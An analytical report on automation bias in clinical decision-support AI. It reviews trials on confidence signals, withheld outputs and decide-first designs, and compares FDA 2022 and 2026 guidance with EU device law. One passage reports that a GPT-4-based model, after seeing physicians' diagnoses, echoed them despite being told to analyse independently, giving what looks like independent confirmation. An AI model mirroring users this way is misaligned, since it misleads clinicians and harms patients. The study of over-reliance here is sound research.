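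Suppose 50 of a tool's 1,000 answers are wrong, and physicians without a signal catch 25 of those. With a signal, they catch 80% of the wrong answers that it flags but only 10% of those it marks green. If it flags 40 of the 50, they catch 33. If it flags only 20, they catch 19, fewer than without the signal. On these invented figures, the signal has to flag at least 29 of the 50 errors for physicians to catch more errors than they would without it.

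Confidence scores attached to a detection tool's alerts would not reduce omission errors. When GI Genius misses a polyp, for example, it draws no square around it, so it has nowhere to show a low score.

### Withholding the output

Withholding doubtful outputs is an appealing design change because clinicians can't follow a wrong output they never see. But developers often assume that when an output is withheld, clinicians will behave as if they had no AI at all. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine US states and the same kind of patient as in the 2023 study.

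Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The model got at least one diagnosis wrong for three of those six. One group of clinicians saw every prediction, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

| Treatment decisions where the model was wrong or withheld its prediction | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
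|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated unnecessarily, out of those who did not need the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated, out of those who needed the treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but it did not help the patients who needed treatment. Clinicians left about 11 more of every 100 such patients untreated than when they worked without AI. In acute respiratory failure, failing to treat these patients may be more dangerous than treating patients unnecessarily.

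The clinicians may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm before starting that it didn't mean this. The predictions still shown may also have made other diagnoses come to mind more easily. Either way, being told that the model had deferred affected their decisions.

Real products would probably do worse, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. A company's software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show some wrong ones and withhold more correct ones than the researchers did.

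Experience with decision-support tools may help. In one study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used such tools at work and by 12 points among those who had not. The experienced group recovered all 9 points, while the others recovered only 3. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

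### Having the clinician decide first

Software can hide its output until the clinician has recorded an opinion. This should help most with omission errors, since a radiologist, for example, will already have searched the whole image.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had seventy American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others wrote down their own answers before seeing it. Overall, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9%.

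The researchers did not insert errors or score the model's mistakes separately, so their result does not show that deciding first fails to reduce over-reliance. The model alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it, so following it was usually a good policy. With a tool that good, encouraging independence may mainly increase under-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped physicians much less once they had formed their own hypotheses.

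Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Answering first therefore didn't stop them from accepting some bad advice.

Physicians also spent about a minute longer per case when they decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At 20 cases a day, 92 seconds per case would add up to about half an hour.

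The order also affected the AI. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, the researchers told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. But in a sample of cases where the physician went first, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A physician with a wrong idea could therefore receive what looks like independent confirmation. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that this influence can help or harm. A developer could avoid it by having the AI answer before it receives the physician's diagnoses.

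Results for other measures that force users to think are also inconsistent. *AI Watchdog* calls them more reliable than explanations in one-off decisions, but cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures that reduce over-reliance most often frustrate users, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Patients may appreciate such measures more than users do. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to AI-supported diagnosis disappeared when the physician assessed the case independently before seeing the AI's output.

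Some products can't use this measure. GI Genius marks live video, and if the software waited for the endoscopist to finish looking, the camera might already have passed the polyp.

### Why a checklist of features proves little

If a regulator required every decision-support tool to explain its output, a company could comply with either a ranked list of diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. In Spitzer's trial, radiologists followed wrong answers at least twice as often with the ranked list as with step-by-step reasoning. A requirement to show confidence would have the same weakness, because a signal that misses most errors looks the same as one that finds them.

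The ranking of safety measures is a better guide to what a company should try first than to what will work. Withholding wrong outputs ranks highest, but it left as many patients untreated as showing them did. The ranking is based on the assumption that a design change removes the hazard whatever the user does. With over-reliance, the hazard is partly the user's response to the software, which a design change can alter in unintended ways.

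The developer would therefore have to test the measure in its own product. The developer of the X-ray program could give one group of radiologists plain drafts and another group the same drafts with a confidence signal. The drafts would include errors the program has actually made. The developer would report how many errors each group caught, how many correct drafts they rejected and how long they took. If a later update changed which errors the signal detects, the developer would need to retest at least the signal.

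The regulator could still use the ranking to question a weak application. If a company relies on a warning, a reviewer can ask why it didn't try changing the screen and how it verified that the warning works.

### Measures cheap enough to require anyway

Some measures take so little time that waiting for proof that they work may be a mistake. If Advisor Pro displayed a question about whether the patient had started or changed another drug, physicians might need five seconds to answer it. A clinic that approves 2,000 recommendations a year would spend less than three hours a year on the question, and preventing one episode of severe low blood sugar would easily justify that time. In the earlier cost example, the physicians' time for a new simulation came to $9,000, and a test of that size might still miss a small benefit. Regulators also require many warnings on drugs and devices without testing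 each one in a trial.

This argument is persuasive for plain facts about the tool, such as which data it didn't use or which conditions it often misses. Such facts are unlikely to mislead anyone, and a clinician can't allow for a weakness the company hasn't disclosed.

The argument is much weaker for measures that change what clinicians see from case to case. Showing a confidence signal or withholding an output may be easy to program, but either can make decisions worse. Physicians could start ticking off even the question about other drugs without reading it, and a reviewer who saw that the tool included the question could conclude that the company had solved the problem.

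A regulator could require the cheap disclosures from every company and demand a test of any measure that could plausibly mislead. It could also give no credit to measures without evidence. If a company expects 20 dangerous recommendations in every 1,000 and adds an untested warning, it should assume in its risk file that the warning stops none of them.

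## Which tools a requirement would reach

A requirement to test for over-reliance before approval would bind only products that need approval. Many programs that advise American clinicians do not, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The exclusion has four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
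2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

The first criterion is enough to classify most of today's AI products as devices. The FDA's list consists mostly of radiology products, and software that analyzes medical images is a device however well it explains its output. The distinction can be fine, since the FDA treats a single blood glucose result as information but the readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. The other criteria matter mainly for software that uses the patient's record and the medical literature.

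### What the fourth criterion takes for granted

The fourth criterion exempts a tool from FDA review because clinicians can check its advice. But over-reliance occurs when clinicians could have checked the advice and didn't. A physician who accepts a drug recommendation without opening the guideline linked beside it has over-relied on the software, which may still fully meet the criterion.

The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and users, identify its inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and show what is known and unknown about the patient. All of this concerns the information available to the clinician. In the first Pakistani trial, physicians had the whole written case, and altered recommendations still misled them.

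There is a reasonable defence of where Congress drew the line. Textbooks and guidelines influence physicians too, and nobody tests whether physicians trust them too much. A program that lists known interactions between two drugs is similar to a reference book. The comparison is weaker for a program that reads a patient's record and picks a treatment, because a textbook leaves the physician to work out how its advice applies to the patient.

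The FDA recognises that the opportunity to review may be inadequate in practice, and says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the fourth criterion. At an agency session in March 2026, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations for how to design such a test but may request usability information if it doubts that a product qualifies, according to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). A developer can ask the FDA whether its product is a device, but otherwise makes that judgement itself.

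### Automation bias in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

The number of products that avoid review depends on how the FDA interprets the criteria. Its 2022 guidance was strict, but the agency replaced it in January 2026 without inviting public comment. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed both versions, the older under the misleading title *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) and the newer as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

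| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Explained under criterion 3 and applied to criterion 4 as well | Explained under criterion 4 only |
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3, partly because people may accept one answer more readily than a list | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
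| A risk score | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA will not enforce the rules where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Explaining the method | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user |

Law firms have described the FDA's change to its discussion of automation bias differently. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, an article in JD Supra, reports that the FDA removed the discussion of automation bias and urgency. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says the FDA moved the reference to automation bias to the fourth criterion.

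Cooley is right. The 2026 text has the same definition of automation bias under criterion 4, the same distinction between commission and omission errors, and the same warning that the bias increases when a decision is urgent. The FDA deleted only the sentences linking the bias to a single answer. JD Supra's description is accurate for criterion 3, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the FDA no longer considers the bias.

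The deleted claim was not well established. In Spitzer's trial, radiologists followed a wrong first answer far more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw one diagnosis. Cooley also complains that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace paper. That is a fair criticism of the document, but the later experiments with clinicians show that the agency was right to worry about the bias.

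The firms also disagree about transparency. Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Key Updates to CDS Software Guidance* argues that the new text makes it harder for "black box" models to qualify. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* considers the transparency requirements softer. The second reading fits the text better. In the 2022 version, the FDA already asked for plain-language descriptions of the data and validation. It also asked for the logic or methods, which the 2026 version mentions only as something a summary could include. The FDA did add advice to avoid information overload and put the most relevant facts first, which could help a busy physician more than a longer technical description.

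### One antibiotic, and no time to think

The new policy on single recommendations is enforcement discretion, meaning the software is still legally a device but the FDA does not intend to apply the device requirements to it. The agency could withdraw the policy by revising its guidance, but only Congress can change the exclusion.

One of the FDA's examples of software it does not review recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail the first criterion and the FDA would regulate it, even though the extra data might well make the recommendation more accurate.

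The antibiotic software in the FDA's example does not take allergies as an input. If a patient has just mentioned a bad reaction to the recommended drug, the physician needs to notice the conflict, much as a physician using Advisor Pro needs to remember a recent change to another drug. A test with users could show how often physicians notice, but the new policy does not require the software's maker to run one for the FDA.

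The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate limits the policy less than it seems to. National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. For many infections, more than one drug would work, and a tool that shows only one may make the others seem unsuitable.

The FDA still regulates software meant for urgent decisions, reasoning that a clinician who must act immediately has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. Faruq and Deoras (2026) give pairs of examples in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides for the March session. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke qualifies for enforcement discretion, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours does not. Advice on chronic back pain also qualifies, unlike advice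 on back pain after an accident.

The first version of the 2026 guidance still listed urgency in one place under criterion 3, which National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The FDA corrected it on 29 January. Moving urgency to criterion 4 has little effect, because software must meet all four criteria and, under the new enforcement policy, the FDA overlooks only a failure to meet the third. Deoras softened the rule at the session, however, saying that software that predicts harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail and that some alerts may qualify if clinicians have enough time to consider them.

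In its test, the agency considers how urgent the decision is, but a clinician's workload may matter just as much. A physician has days to choose a treatment for chronic back pain but may approve the tool's recommendation in seconds if the appointment lasts ten minutes and the next patient is waiting.

### The case for leaving software alone

Marty Makary, a surgeon, was FDA commissioner when the agency issued the 2026 guidance. He left in May, according to KIOS's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026). In an interview on the day of the announcement, he said of products that only provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He said the agency would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result, but would promote such products and guard against major safety concerns. He also objected to putting a "rubber stamp" on software that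 keeps improving, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* reports that he promised on X that the FDA would get "out of the way" of decision-support tools that doctors find useful.

A serious argument against requiring the tests is that clinicians can open a general chatbot on their phones whatever the FDA decides. If the agency makes it slow and expensive to sell a medical version with checked sources, some clinicians will use the general one, which may be worse.

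Opponents of the 2022 text made a more legal argument. Brad Thompson, a regulatory attorney, called the exclusion of urgent decisions "extra-statutory", meaning that Congress never wrote that condition. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, he argues that such conditions restrict developers and the physicians who use their products. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022) likewise described the FDA's interpretation as narrower than Congress intended. Developers also had reason to feel misled. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, several types of software eligible under the 2019 draft no longer qualified under the final version.

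The wording of the statute partly supports these critics. It mentions neither urgency nor the number of options, and a single option still counts as a recommendation. But the fourth criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and someone with thirty seconds to act probably could not do that. By keeping urgency under criterion 4 and relaxing its position on single answers, the FDA therefore follows the statute more closely than it did in its 2022 text.

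### The most persuasive tools

The case against the narrower scope is that it exempts software that may be especially good at persuading clinicians. A language model can explain its diagnosis in fluent prose, cite a guideline and answer a follow-up question, unlike a colonoscopy tool that only puts a green square on the monitor. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* reports that Ranji, a physician who directs a centre on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded that the FDA had significantly relaxed its oversight while the use of generative AI in diagnosis was growing rapidly. In the same week, OpenAI unveiled a product designed to comply with US health privacy law, according to The Daily Upside's *Wearable Devices Dominate CES as FDA Loosens Rules*.

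The criteria also favour design features that do not reliably reduce over-reliance. The third criterion favours a list of options, the format that did worst in Spitzer's trial. The fourth favours explanations, but radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown a single diagnosis. The cases in that trial included scans, so the FDA would probably regulate a product that did the same job. A text-only assistant could present its answers in the same formats without being tested.

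The claim that exempt tools are more persuasive than regulated ones is a plausible inference, but nobody has directly compared over-reliance on the two. Each error by an exempt tool may also do less harm, because exempt tools exclude urgent decisions. But non-urgent decisions can still be serious, and the FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer.

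### Three products under two laws

The table shows how the US criteria and EU device law apply to the invented X-ray program, a sepsis alert for hospital wards, and a language-model assistant that answers clinicians' questions about their patients.

| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Program that drafts X-ray reports from the image | Device, because it analyses an image | Device in class IIa or above, probably IIb or III |
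| Alert that warns staff of possible sepsis | Device, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision | Device, probably in class IIb or III |
| Assistant that answers clinicians' questions | Often exempt or not subject to enforcement, if clinicians can review the basis and the decision is not urgent | Device in class IIa or above if its maker intends it to inform decisions about individual patients |

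A premarket requirement would cover a program that analyzes X-ray images. It would not cover one that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis, because the FDA lists such programs among those it does not intend to regulate. Yet a radiologist could sign a wrong diagnosis from either program without thinking.

**The sepsis alert** fails the third and fourth criteria in the FDA's example. A developer might try to avoid the requirement by replacing the alarm with a score that doctors see on their daily rounds. The FDA could still object because sepsis is so urgent. If the developer succeeded, doctors could still take a low score as reassurance, so the risk of omission errors would remain.

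**The language-model assistant** is the hardest to classify. Deoras said that a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables clinicians to review the basis for its recommendations. Links to guidelines would help clinicians check whether a guideline supports the answer, but wouldn't show why the model chose that guideline over another. The classification can also change mid-conversation. A physician's question about long-term blood pressure treatment may fall outside the FDA's oversight, but the same physician's question about a patient who has just collapsed would fall under it. If the physician uploads an X-ray for interpretation, the software also fails the first criterion.

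If the assistant is exempt, any requirements regulators might attach to approval will not apply to it. The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI (2026) concerns medical devices, as do the providers' comments that Vaidya describes.

The EU has no equivalent of the fourth criterion, so software stays regulated even if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Rule 11 of the EU's device regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, and raises it to IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. All three products would therefore generally need review by a notified body, which would also make them high-risk under the AI Act. An assistant that only retrieves general reference material would probably not be a device. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on the purpose its maker declares, so a general chatbot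 whose maker disclaims medical use can fall outside EU device law as well.

### Designing for the exemption

If approval required a costly test of over-reliance, some developers would presumably change their products to avoid it. They could remove a feature that analyses images, offer several options instead of one, add references, or state that the product is not for emergencies. Some of these changes would help patients. Showing the evidence behind a recommendation is useful even if the developer does it for legal reasons. But a statement that the product is not for emergencies may not change how people use it.

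How much this matters depends on how many decisions move to exempt tools. In an invented example, over-reliance spoils 30 of every 1,000 decisions made with regulated tools and 50 of every 1,000 made with exempt tools, and a test requirement would reduce the first figure to 20. If a share *x* of the decisions made with regulated tools moves to exempt tools, the average across those decisions becomes 20 + 30*x* per 1,000, so the requirement still helps if less than a third of them move. A larger shift seems unlikely in radiology, where a product that stopped analysing images would have little else to offer. It seems more plausible among tools that work from patient records.

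The FDA could reduce the incentive by asking for similar evidence on both sides of the line. A developer that claims clinicians can independently review its recommendations could show a small group of clinicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations and report how many errors they catch. The agency already reserves the right to request usability information, so publishing a method for this would be a modest extension. Critics such as Thompson would probably say it goes beyond the statute, and they would have a point, because the criterion refers to what the maker intends, not how clinicians behave.

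The statute also lets the health secretary bring a particular software function back under device law if, after notice and public comment, the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Evidence for such a finding would be hard to collect because makers of exempt software don't have to report malfunctions and injuries to the FDA.

### Use beyond the approved purpose

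A product that passes a demanding test may still be used in situations the test did not cover. A company tests its product with the users and patients named in its application. Practitioners may then use it for other purposes, although the company is not allowed to promote those uses. Mathias and colleagues list "indication creep", a gradual shift towards such uses, as a risk.

A hospital might, for example, use the X-ray program on children when the company has tested it only on adults. In the earlier figures, right drafts raise radiologists' accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong ones lower it by 30, for a net gain of 8 points if 5% of adult drafts are wrong. If 30% of the drafts for children were wrong and radiologists responded in the same way, the program would lower their accuracy by 2 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30). The hospital could not learn this from the adult test, even though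 that test's result would be correct for adults.

Exempt software has a similar problem, because its legal status depends on the use its maker intends. An emergency doctor can consult an antibiotic program about a patient in septic shock even if the maker designed it for routine infections. The program is exempt because doctors can review the basis of its recommendations, but in this case the doctor has no time to do so.

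A premarket requirement could cover the wider uses that a company can foresee. The EU's AI Act similarly requires human oversight to address reasonably foreseeable misuse. The maker of the X-ray program could have it read the patient's age from the image file and block draft reports for children, and a reviewer could check that this works. A language-model assistant is much harder to restrict because it would have to infer from a few typed words whether the patient is a child or the decision is urgent. To find uses that nobody foresaw, hospitals would have to check their own records of who used the software and for which patients.
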